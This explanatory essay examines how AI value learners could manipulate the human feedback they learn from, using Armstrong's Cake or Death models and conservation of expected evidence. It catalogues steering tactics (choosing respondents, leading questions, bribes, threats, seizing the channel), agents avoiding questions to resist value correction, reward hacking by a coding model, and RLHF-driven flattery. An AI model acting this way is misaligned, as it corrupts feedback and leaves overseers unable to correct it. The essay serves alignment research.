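# Detecting When an AI System Manipulates the Human Feedback It Learns From

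## What does it mean for an AI system to manipulate the people it learns from?

Many AI systems learn what to aim for from the people who use or supervise them. A person rates an answer, picks the better of two outputs or corrects a mistake, and the system adjusts to fit. But the system's actions also affect this feedback, sometimes in ways that make it worse evidence of what people want. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, treat this as a kind of manipulation and have proposed several ways to detect it. One family of proposals uses a law of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Under this law, people who update their beliefs properly can't expect in advance that the evidence will move them in a particular direction.

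### Why systems learn their goals from people

It is hard to write down a goal as a score that an AI system can learn from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw no clear way to turn a robot's sensor readings into a score for how well it scrambles eggs. A robot trained on a simple score that roughly captures the task often earns a high score without doing what anyone wanted. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe the usual cycle, in which the designer writes a rough score, the system finds an easy way to earn it, the designer patches the score, and the process repeats.

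People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, and Christiano and colleagues used this ability to train a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A program fitted a scoring rule to the choices while the robot trained to score highly under the current version of the rule. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach it a backflip. Because the fitting and the training ran at the same time, the clips people judged next showed the half-trained robot's own behaviour.

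Newer methods take their feedback from ordinary use. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained language models on users' follow-up messages, such as complaints that a reply ignored the requested format, from 14,000 real, unrated conversations. Other models had written the replies in those conversations, so the model in training had no influence on the messages it learned from. The method can also run live, updating the model after each message, and the group tried continual adaptation on simulated users with different tastes. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes shopping assistants that learn from what customers buy and the instructions they give in chat. These customers supply feedback while talking to the kind of system that will learn from it.

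Feedback here means any human response the system learns from, such as an answer, a rating, a choice between outputs, or a correction. *REALab* (2020), a study of systems that tamper with their own feedback, argues that every such channel is open to influence. A user may approve of an action they would have rejected before the system influenced them.

A value learner is a system that is uncertain which goals to pursue and uses feedback to find out. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that this differs from learning facts, because the system already has provisional goals while it learns others, and those goals can affect how it asks for feedback. Armstrong's value learner assigns a probability to each candidate set of values. No general system of that kind existed in 2015, and the language models in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues don't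 keep such probabilities either, since their training changes behaviour directly. The theory assumes explicit probabilities because they allow an exact statement of what goes wrong.

### One question, put to a parent

Armstrong and colleagues give the smallest useful example. A child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask one parent. The only action is asking either the mother or the father, and the only observation is the parent's answer, "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible complete records of what happened.

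A reward function is a rule that assigns a score to each possible course of events, here each of the four records. The child is choosing between two reward functions. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker function gives every record 10 points and the doctor function gives every record 1. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. "Ask the mother" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin to decide whom to ask". The learning process is the rule that turns a complete record h into a probability P(R | h) for each reward function R. This child takes any answer as final, so after hearing "banker" the child gives the banker function probability 1 and the doctor function probability 0.

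Now suppose the child is sure that the parents agree with each other, and thinks it equally likely that they favour either career. Before asking, the probability of the banker function is ½. That is the prior. After the answer it becomes 1 or 0, and that is the posterior. An expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability:

- expected posterior for banking: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½
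- expected reward: ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

It makes no difference which parent the child asks. Suppose instead the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The expected posterior for banking is then 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if the father, so the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

### Ways to steer an answer

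In 2015, Armstrong listed ways a system could manipulate people if it learns its values by asking them questions and has a good model of them. The list runs roughly from mild to extreme, starting with choosing whom to ask. In an invented example, an office assistant has to learn whether a company cares more about speed or careful checking, and speed is the easier goal to score well on.

The assistant could put its question to the sales team and not the auditors. It could ask when people are tired, or when they are especially alert if that works better. It could use ambiguous language, or exploit a term that it uses differently from its respondents. Nearly everybody will say yes to "May I skip unnecessary checks?", but what they have agreed to depends on which checks count as unnecessary. The assistant could also ask a leading question, such as "You wouldn't want customers to wait, would you?"

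Wording can influence people's choices without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear the equivalent fact that it has a 10% fatality rate.

A system can manipulate people more subtly by choosing which examples to show them. Armstrong points to the trolley problem, a pair of thought experiments in which you can save several people from a runaway train, either by pulling a lever to divert it towards one person or by pushing someone in front of it. The two cases are formally very similar, but people react to them quite differently. If designers expect a system to generalise from a few simple cases, the system can present whichever case favours its current goals. If it asks only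 about the lever, it "learns" that people accept killing one person to save several, and if it asks only about the push, it learns that they don't. Every respondent answers sincerely, and the distortion comes entirely from the system's choice of question.

At the far end of the list, the system bribes or threatens a respondent, or takes over the communication channel and feeds itself the answers. Unlike the earlier cases, these can corrupt the feedback without changing anybody's mind. A respondent who takes a bribe reports a different view but still holds the original one, and if the system has seized the channel, the respondent may never learn that there was a question.

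Steering does not require anything so dramatic, or even much intelligence. Armstrong's post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) describes a bot that runs an internet forum. Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with the source of the reward. The designers reward the bot for letting authorized users into the secret parts of the forum, and users count as authorized if they know the password, "Fidelio". At first the bot only checks what users type. Then the designers let it send users one fixed message asking for the password, which causes no problem. But once they let it send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and let them all in.

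A correct password was evidence that someone had authorised the user, but it stopped being evidence once the bot began handing it out. This is true even though nobody has lied to the users and they are probably quite pleased.

### Steering, teaching and informing

Many innocent actions also change people's answers. Someone who asks for the heating at 23 degrees may ask for 20 after hearing how much 23 costs. The assistant that mentioned the price has influenced the answer, perhaps predictably, but the new answer is a better guide to what the person wants than the old one.

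Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, to avoid having to judge which influence is harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that this would count a program as manipulative if it orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. The program's purpose is to change what pupils believe, and a pupil can knowingly ask for that change.

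True statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues note that you can keep someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and offering well-reasoned arguments as legitimate ways to change someone's mind, but not bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges in it that the question can get "ethically complicated", which seems right, because someone always has to choose which evidence to share.

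The working definition of manipulation here is steering a person's answer in a way that makes the answer a worse guide to what the person wants or would judge if well informed. Under this definition, the price of heating is not manipulation, but the list of plane crashes is, because someone who also knew how many flights land safely would judge differently. Bribes and forged answers also count as manipulation.

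*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the published definition closest to the working definition used here. It counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that they have seen all the available relevant information and have had adequate time to think. Tarsney deliberately does not require that they then reason well, so an evaluator can put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude without first deciding what a rational person ought to think. The working definition instead concerns the answer's value as evidence. This difference matters for forged answers, which are about the worst thing that can happen to a value learner but fall outside Tarsney's definition because they don't move anyone's choice.

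Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main candidates by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds that each has trouble with some clear cases. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses another, on which influence is manipulative when the influencer is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the person. The working definition also has a weakness, because it assumes that the answer can be a guide to something the person wants or would judge. If someone says yes to pulling the lever in the trolley problem and no to pushing the man, and still gives both answers after a week's thought, it is not obvious what those answers would be a guide to.

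### Three places to test

A test for manipulation needs something to measure, and there are three candidates.

One baseline is the system's own current beliefs about values. Armstrong proposed comparing the probability a value learner now gives each set of values with the average probability it expects to give that set after each action it could take. The child who knows that the parents disagree would fail this test, because asking the mother moves the expected probability of banking to 1. Designers could run this comparison before the system asks anyone anything, which is a large advantage. But they need a system whose probabilities they can read, and the comparison can reveal only steering that the system itself foresees.

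A test can also look at the beliefs of the person answering. Tarsney suggests comparing what people believe or choose before exposure to the system, what they believe or choose afterward, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and concludes that the method is not realistic at scale. A test that tracks only beliefs would also miss bribes and forgeries, which can leave beliefs unchanged.

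The remaining candidate is an outside auditor's forecast of how people would answer without the system's influence, which the auditor compares with how they do answer. Carroll and colleagues review attempts of this kind for recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. These attempts estimate "natural shifts", the changes in people's preferences that would have happened with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and the auditor's choice among them partly determines what will look like manipulation.

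The three can give very different results in the forum bot example. Suppose one visitor in twenty already knows the password. The bot's own forecasts reveal the manipulation, because it expects a given visitor to type "Fidelio" with probability 0.05 if it keeps quiet and close to 1 if it tells them the password. An auditor who expected one correct password from twenty visitors and saw twenty would also notice. But an examiner who looked only at the users' beliefs would find that each user had acquired one new, true belief.

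### Misses and false alarms

A test for manipulation can miss real manipulation, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging innocent influence. A rule that flags only false statements would miss the plane crash example, which contains none. Flagging every deliberate change in someone's beliefs would catch that example, but it would also raise false alarms in the mathematics exercise and heating price examples.

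When manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 exchanges in 1,000 involve manipulation, and that a test catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the others. It produces 9 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only one flag in twelve is correct. That may be tolerable if a flag just sends the exchange to a human reviewer, but if a flag stops the system from acting, the system will often be unable to tell people things they would want to know before they answer.

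Misses pose a different problem because they may not stay rare. If designers penalise a system in training for whatever the test flags, they push its policy away from the kinds of steering the test catches, possibly towards the kinds it misses. A test that missed one case in ten before training could miss most cases afterwards.

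## Why would a system that learns values want to steer the answers?

A value learner has provisional goals while it is still learning. Designers can't avoid this by giving it no goals, because then it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Since the system chooses actions that affect what it will learn, its current values partly determine its future ones, a problem Armstrong calls motivated value selection. The system "wants" to steer the answers only in the sense that steering has a higher expected score than not steering, and simple arithmetic shows how that can happen.

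### Dewey's value learner

The agent in these calculations goes back to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey was worried about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. People don't ultimately care about collecting reward, so Dewey expected very capable agents of this kind to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Dewey instead proposed an agent that doesn't know its reward function at the start. It learns the function and maximises it, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence.

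Armstrong writes down how such an agent chooses. In slightly simplified notation, each action a gets the score

score(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_R P(R | w) × R(w) ]

Here w is a world, meaning one complete course of events, and P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world given the evidence so far, e, and the action, a. R(w) is the number of points that reward function R gives w. P(R | w) is the probability that R is the correct reward function if the agent is in w. The agent computes this sum for each action and takes the action with the highest score.

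"Correct" here means whatever the designers programmed the agent to treat as settling the matter, such as a programmer's answer, not moral truth. All the learning and most of the mistakes happen in P(R | w).

### Cake or Death

The standard example comes from Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. It assigns probability ½ to a cake function, which awards one point per cake, and ½ to a death function, which awards one point per death. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which is right without losing any points, and it will treat the answer as final.

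If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because by its divided values they are worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 points and the cake only ½ × 1 = 0.5. That leaves three possible worlds:

| World | What the agent then does | Points from the cake function | Points from the death function |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks and hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 1 | 0 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 0 | 3 |
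| It doesn't ask | Causes three deaths | 0 | 3 |

Obviously it should ask. In the naive version of the problem it doesn't, because of a small slip in the formula. Where the designer should have written P(R | w), the formula has P(R | e, a), the probability that R is correct given the evidence so far and the action. The agent can't predict the programmer's answer, so this probability is ½ for both functions whether it asks or not:

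- ask: ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) + ½ × (½ × 0 + ½ × 3) = 1
- don't ask: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5

Asking changes what the agent does only if the programmer says "cake". The agent will then bake a cake and value it at a full point. But it currently values a cake at half a point and three deaths at 1.5, so it considers baking the cake a bad choice. If the programmer says "death", the agent will do what it was going to do anyway. Judged by its current values, asking can therefore make the outcome worse but never better. An agent that judges its future choices by its present values will generally resist changes to those values.

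The same slip can cause trouble even when nothing sinister is involved. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post explaining Dewey's proposal, describes a drone that has to deliver your sandwich to either your home or your office. It doesn't know where you are, but it could find out with a little effort. Because its current values favor both destinations equally, it won't make that effort.

The repair is to put P(R | w) back. The cake function now has probability 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and the death function has probability 1 in the world where the programmer says "death":

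- ask: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2
- don't ask: 1.5

Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. He finds a partial form of it in Dewey's paper, which does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

### Knowing the answer and not asking

Suppose the agent uses the repaired formula, but has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". The world where it hears "death" is now impossible:

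- ask: 1 × 1 = 1
- don't ask: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5

In this sophisticated version of the problem, the agent stays silent and three people die, even though its beliefs about the programmer are entirely accurate. The fault is that P(R | w) is still ½ for each function in the world where the agent doesn't ask. Its values change only when it hears an answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be. Armstrong likens this to plausible deniability. For example, a child who knows that a parent would say no to a biscuit may take it without asking.

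The agent may avoid asking even when it isn't certain what the answer will be. If it expects "cake" with probability p, asking scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p, which is more than 1.5 only if p is below ¾. So it stops asking once it is more than 75% confident of the less rewarding answer. Its designers might see it ask many questions and conclude that it was keen to learn, unless they noticed which questions it didn't ask.

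Now reverse the payoffs, so that the agent can make three cakes or cause one death, and it still expects to hear "cake":

- ask: 1 × 3 = 3
- don't ask: ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

The agent will bake three cakes whichever answer the programmer gives. The answer changes only how many points the agent counts for baking them. Even so, the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 points to hear the programmer say "cake", and Armstrong notes that the sacrifice could include "some very painful impacts on humanity".

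So far the agent has only chosen whether to ask. If it can also influence the answer, the same calculation gives it a reason to do so. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can ask Happy Harry, who will answer "cake", or Gory Gertrude, who will answer "death". There are 100 Harrys and one Gertrude. With the original payoffs, asking a Harry is worth 1, asking nobody is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent asks Gertrude.

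Telling the agent to follow the majority wouldn't necessarily help. In this scenario, it also creates the next generation of 1,000 people before it asks, and it can make all of them Gertrudes.

One reader of the 2012 post objected that the sophisticated problem disappears if the description of a world includes what the programmer would say if asked. A properly built Bayesian agent would indeed lack this incentive, but the formula doesn't guarantee that P(R | w) has the property this requires, so the designers have to build it in. Statements that mix facts with values, such as "the harder task is the right one", make that more difficult.

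### The same behaviour from trial and error

The Cake or Death agent works out its expected score before acting. Armstrong and colleagues got the same behaviour from simple programs that learned by trial and error. They turned the example of the child choosing a career into a grid of twelve squares. The father is one step to one side of the starting square, and the mother is two steps to the other side. Money lies one step up and a stethoscope one step down. Reaching the money earns 10 points under the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point under the doctor function. Each step subtracts 0.1 points under both. If the agent asks neither parent, each function keeps a probability of ½.

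In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three steps and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking, which scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor function, which either parent would have confirmed, this scores −0.1.

In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother and then back to the money, which scored 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker function, but the agent could count the full 10 points only after hearing the mother's answer. The detour lowered its score under both the banker and doctor functions.

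These experiments show that an agent can exploit a faulty learning rule even when nobody has programmed it to avoid questions or seek convenient answers. They can't show how common such rules are in real systems, because the researchers wrote the faulty rule themselves.

### When feedback becomes a target

An agent has a reason to steer the answers only if it starts acting on its goal before it has finished learning it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the function that somebody put there an hour ago cannot change it, but if it is told to maximise whichever function will be there an hour from now, it can write its own. Developers usually learn a reward function in one stage and optimise for it in another. When a system does both at once, and its actions can affect the feedback, it can get more reward by influencing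 that feedback.

*Value learners and wireheading* suggests asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise the system's expected score. It often would for an agent whose goals depend on what people tell it later. For a real system, the answer depends on how its developers collect the feedback.

Developers could collect all the human feedback in advance, fit a reward model (a program that predicts how people would score an output) and then freeze that model during training. The system can't gain by changing people's answers, because they have already been collected. But it can still learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes early experiments in which agents did this with frozen reward models, and nobody could correct the loopholes because there was no new feedback. Christiano and colleagues likewise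 found that collecting feedback during training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Collecting feedback during training therefore involves a trade-off, because it lets people correct the system but also gives the system a chance to steer their answers.

Freezing the reward model doesn't stop a system from influencing people for other reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot with a reward model based on the preferences of one user, Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers collected those preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The chatbot no longer learns from Charlie's feedback, so it has no reason to steer it, but it still affects what he thinks.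 Retraining the chatbot from time to time might not help, because by then a user in Charlie's position may repeat the old preferences.

Many developers of language models collect feedback in repeated rounds. In each round, they fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, train the language model to score highly on the reward model, and use the updated language model to write new pairs for the next round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this cycle and names Claude and the Llama series as systems trained this way.

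The reward model stays fixed during each round of training, so the language model isn't directly rewarded for shifting the raters' future opinions. It therefore has much less reason to scheme over the long term than the Cake or Death agent. But if a response wins a comparison because it flatters the rater, the next reward model may learn to score flattery highly, and the next round of training will produce more of it. This can happen without the language model foreseeing it, because training rewards whatever persuades the raters. Carroll and colleagues expect this kind of training to encourage models to flatter, sound authoritative and hide information unless developers take special measures, and researchers have since observed some of these habits in trained models.

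It also matters who chooses the questions. Christiano and colleagues fitted several versions of their scoring rule and sent people the pairs of clips on which the versions disagreed most. The robot's behaviour determined what the clips showed, but unlike Armstrong's agent, which picks Gertrude, the robot couldn't pick the comparisons that suited it.

The most direct incentive arises when a deployed system learns from the people it is influencing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose a recommender system gets its reward from Bob's reaction at each step. The first conspiracy video earns −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100. The total reward becomes positive at the third step, so if the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best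 policy is to convert Bob.

A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. But it would also choose clickbait, because it would count the immediate click and ignore the later loss of users' trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

Some companies now run this loop very fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses into rewards and released a new version of their Composer model as often as every five hours. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer protected its score by asking questions, unlike the Cake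 or Death agent, which protects its score by not asking one. This was a mild case because Composer gave users fewer edits to judge but didn't change what they thought of its edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model fails. That is a good argument about broken code, but it is much weaker when the system earns its reward by winning users over, because those users are unlikely to complain. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method of learning from users' messages can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

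## What does conservation of expected evidence require of a system that learns values?

The silent Cake or Death agent can predict exactly what its programmer would say, but it doesn't change its values until it hears the answer. This would be a strange way to treat an ordinary fact. If you know that tomorrow's forecast will convince you it's going to rain on Saturday, you may as well be convinced today. Conservation of expected evidence states this as an equation, and Armstrong proposes making a value learner's beliefs about values obey it too.

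### The law and its proof

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. If H is true, then either E turns up or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is the prior. Someone who updates by Bayes's rule gives H the probability P(H | E) after seeing E, and P(H | not E) after failing to see it. The right side is therefore the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. With more than two possible observations, the sum has more terms but the proof is the same.

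Suppose you are 80% sure that a shop is open. Open shops have their lights on 90% of the time and closed shops 15% of the time, so your probability of seeing the lights on is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

- lights on: the probability that the shop is open rises to 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96
- lights off: it falls to 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32
- expected posterior: 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.8

Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average change you expect in your confidence be zero. You can still know that your confidence is more likely to rise than fall, as long as the likely rise is small and the less likely fall is large enough to balance it. Probabilists call a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value a martingale, and an ideal Bayesian's beliefs are one.

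Mathematicians have long known conservation of expected evidence as the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it its current name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay about people who count every possible observation in favour of their theory. His main example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof that the accused was a witch, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. If a virtuous life makes guilt more likely, though, a wicked life has to make it less likely. Yudkowsky concludes that no strategy can legitimately raise your expected confidence in "a fixed proposition". The word "fixed" matters when the person gathering evidence can also change whether the proposition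 is true.

### When you shouldn't trust your later self

Philosophers already had a close relative of the law. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which in slightly simplified notation is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

If you assume that you will later give A the probability r, you should give it the probability r now. Averaging over the possible values of r gives conservation of expected evidence.

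Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose you think the probability of rain on Saturday is 0.5, but you're certain that tomorrow you'll think it's 0.7. Today you would sell a bookmaker a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. Tomorrow you would buy it back for 70 cents, losing 20 cents whether or not it rains.

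Critics soon found cases in which people shouldn't obey the principle. David Christensen, in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), attacked both the principle and the betting argument. His best-known example is an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you can predict that you'll believe this evening that you can fly, but you shouldn't believe it now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects this case and several others, including one from William Talbott. In Talbott's case, you are eating spaghetti tonight and know that you will later forget what you ate. You'll remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you'll give a probability of 0.1 to having had it tonight, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

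Briggs answers that you should obey reflection if you are certain that you'll update by Bayes's rule on true evidence. Otherwise, you should take the later probability r and subtract the amount by which you expect it to be too high. On this account the Dutch book shows that you distrust your future reasoning, perhaps for good reason, not that your present beliefs are inconsistent. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) describes van Fraassen's original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general, which excludes taking LSQ.

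The case closest to manipulation involves Persi, a magician so eloquent that he can make you certain of whatever he reports about a fair coin. You are 90% sure that he knows how it landed, and otherwise he is guessing. If he reports heads, your probability of heads should be 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95, but it will be 1, so Briggs's correction is 0.05. Reflection fails here, but the law of averages still holds because he is equally likely to make you certain of heads or of tails, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 equals your present probability of ½. You can therefore foresee that someone will talk you into overconfidence without knowing in which direction.

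Most of these exceptions are encouraging for anyone trying to detect manipulation. A person who knows about the LSQ can predict which way their belief will move, and that prediction is a warning not to trust the later belief. But Briggs also describes an agnostic considering a university where immersion in the professors' outlook will probably turn them into a theist. The university might educate the agnostic, in which case they should start moving towards theism now, or it might ruin their standards of evidence. The agnostic can't tell which from the expected change of belief, because it is the same either way.

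### A coin on a rock

A predictable change doesn't have to involve a mistake. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock. In an hour, you will be able to reach the coin for a few minutes. What is the probability that it will show heads an hour after that?

It seems sensible to start at a probability of ½ and update on what you see. But you can also pick the coin up and put it back whichever way you like.

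| What you do | Expected later probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | ½ |
| Look at it | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ |
| Set it to heads | 1 |
| Set it to tails | 0 |

Setting the coin to heads violates conservation of expected evidence, but you are right to believe afterward that it shows heads. Your action changes whether the proposition "the coin will be showing heads in two hours" is true.

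If the question is instead whether the coin landed heads when it was first tossed, nothing you do on the rock can change the answer. If you set the coin to heads without looking and become more confident that it originally landed heads, you have made a mistake about evidence, much like the person on LSQ.

You can break the law either by updating badly or by doing something that changes the answer to the question. Finding a violation doesn't tell you which has happened, or whether anything bad has happened. The law covers only things that don't depend on your decisions. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* (Armstrong, 2014) illustrates this with pulsars, a kind of star. You can't change your expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but with enough power you could change your estimate for next year by building some.

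The result of the test therefore depends heavily on which proposition is tested. An assistant that mentions the price of heating can predict that the user will ask for 20 degrees instead of 23. Its forecast of what the user will say depends on what it does, so a test of that forecast flags mentioning the price. Its belief about what temperature the user would choose if they knew the price needn't depend on whether it mentions the price, and a test of that belief would not flag the mention. Unfortunately, the assistant can check only the forecast by listening to the user.

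### From beliefs to values

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or* *Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, extended reflection from beliefs to desires. Belief Reflection is the familiar law. Desire Reflection is its twin:

Des_now(X) = E_now[Des_later(X)]

Here Des(X) is how desirable X is to a person, all things considered, and E_now is the average weighted by that person's present beliefs. Arntzenius's example is a customer who gets orange juice every morning by default. Today the customer would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow, but knows that tomorrow they would pay 10 cents to change the order back. The customer would then have paid 20 cents and still get juice. A wise customer would foresee this and decline the first switch, but Arntzenius still finds something "deeply worrying" about desires that foreseeably reverse.

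The principle allows ordinary changes of taste, so you can prefer bananas today and know that you'll prefer oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you'll want an orange for that same lunch.

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that updating on evidence alone should never produce a violation. He argues that you should take the advice of a friend who has your values and starting beliefs but has since learned more, even if the friend can't tell you what they learned. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as that friend.

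This argument doesn't quite apply to a value learner as it stands, because the agent that has heard "cake" no longer has the values of the agent that hasn't. It works only if both versions are trying to find out which reward function is correct. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, a post mainly about tampering that the law permits, "roughly" equates Armstrong's rule with Weak Desire Reflection. The qualifier seems right, because Weak Desire Reflection concerns how desirable an option is, while Armstrong's rule concerns how likely a set of values is to be correct.

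Armstrong calls the rule conservation of expected ethics. For every reward function R and every action a,

E[P_later(R) | a] = P_now(R)

No action may change the expected probability that a given reward function is correct. The agent can still learn a great deal. For example, asking "cake or death?" may move the probability of the cake reward function from ½ to 0 or 1, provided the agent thinks beforehand that the two results are equally likely.

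The rule also has a second form, which compares actions with each other and not with the present. For every R and every pair of actions a and b,

E[P_later(R) | a] = E[P_later(R) | b]

The two forms give noticeably different verdicts on the sophisticated Cake or Death agent, which is split 50–50 and knows that the programmer will say "cake":

- present probability of the cake function: ½
- expected probability if it asks: 1
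- expected probability if it doesn't ask: ½

Under the first form, asking breaks the rule and staying silent obeys it. Designers who screened the agent's actions one at a time by this rule would forbid the question and allow the three deaths. The second form shows only that the two actions lead to different expected values, without treating silence as the standard. The difference points to a fault in the learning rule, not in asking. The coin example gives another reason to prefer the second form, since an agent that hasn't yet decided whether to turn the coin over may have no well-defined present probability of heads for comparison.

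The second form can also hold when the first fails. Suppose the programmer will announce "cake" whether or not the agent asks. Every action then leads to a probability of 1, so the second form holds, but the agent's current probability is still ½, so the first form fails. This agent is slow to update, but it has no reason to steer what it learns, because its actions don't affect which values it ends up with.

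The fix for the original agent satisfies both forms. A comment under *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* summarizes it: "as soon as you know your morals would change, then change them". An agent that can predict the answer "cake" should immediately give the cake function probability 1. It then scores 1 for baking a cake whether or not it asks, and 0 for the three deaths, so it gains nothing by not asking.

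### Statements that mix facts and values

Armstrong then found a case that this doesn't fix. The agent is still split 50–50 between cake and death, but now it can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option. It doesn't yet know which option is easy, but it will find out before it has to act.

With no other information, the system will make three of whichever option turns out to be easy. It values each one at ½, so its expected score is ½ × 3 = 1.5. Suppose a reliable source then tells it that the moral option is the hard one. When it finds out which option is hard, it will know which is right and make one of that, so its expected score drops to 1.

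But the probability of the cake function hasn't changed. Before the announcement there were four equally likely possibilities: cake is right and easy, cake is right and hard, death is right and easy, or death is right and hard. The announcement rules out the two in which the right option is easy. One cake possibility and one death possibility remain, so the agent is still at 50–50 and neither form of the rule detects a change. An agent that expected this announcement would try to avoid hearing it. If it expected to hear "the moral option is the easy one", which would raise its score to 3, it would have a strong incentive to ask.

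Readers objected that this was just bad news. Learning that you need an operation lowers your expected happiness, but it isn't a reason to avoid the doctor. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem supports the objection, since it shows that a coherent Bayesian agent never expects to do better by turning down free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

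The calculation partly supports the readers. Suppose the agent can ask whether the moral option is hard or easy, and assigns equal probability to the two answers. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5. The agent should therefore ask, even though one of the answers would lower the value it expects.

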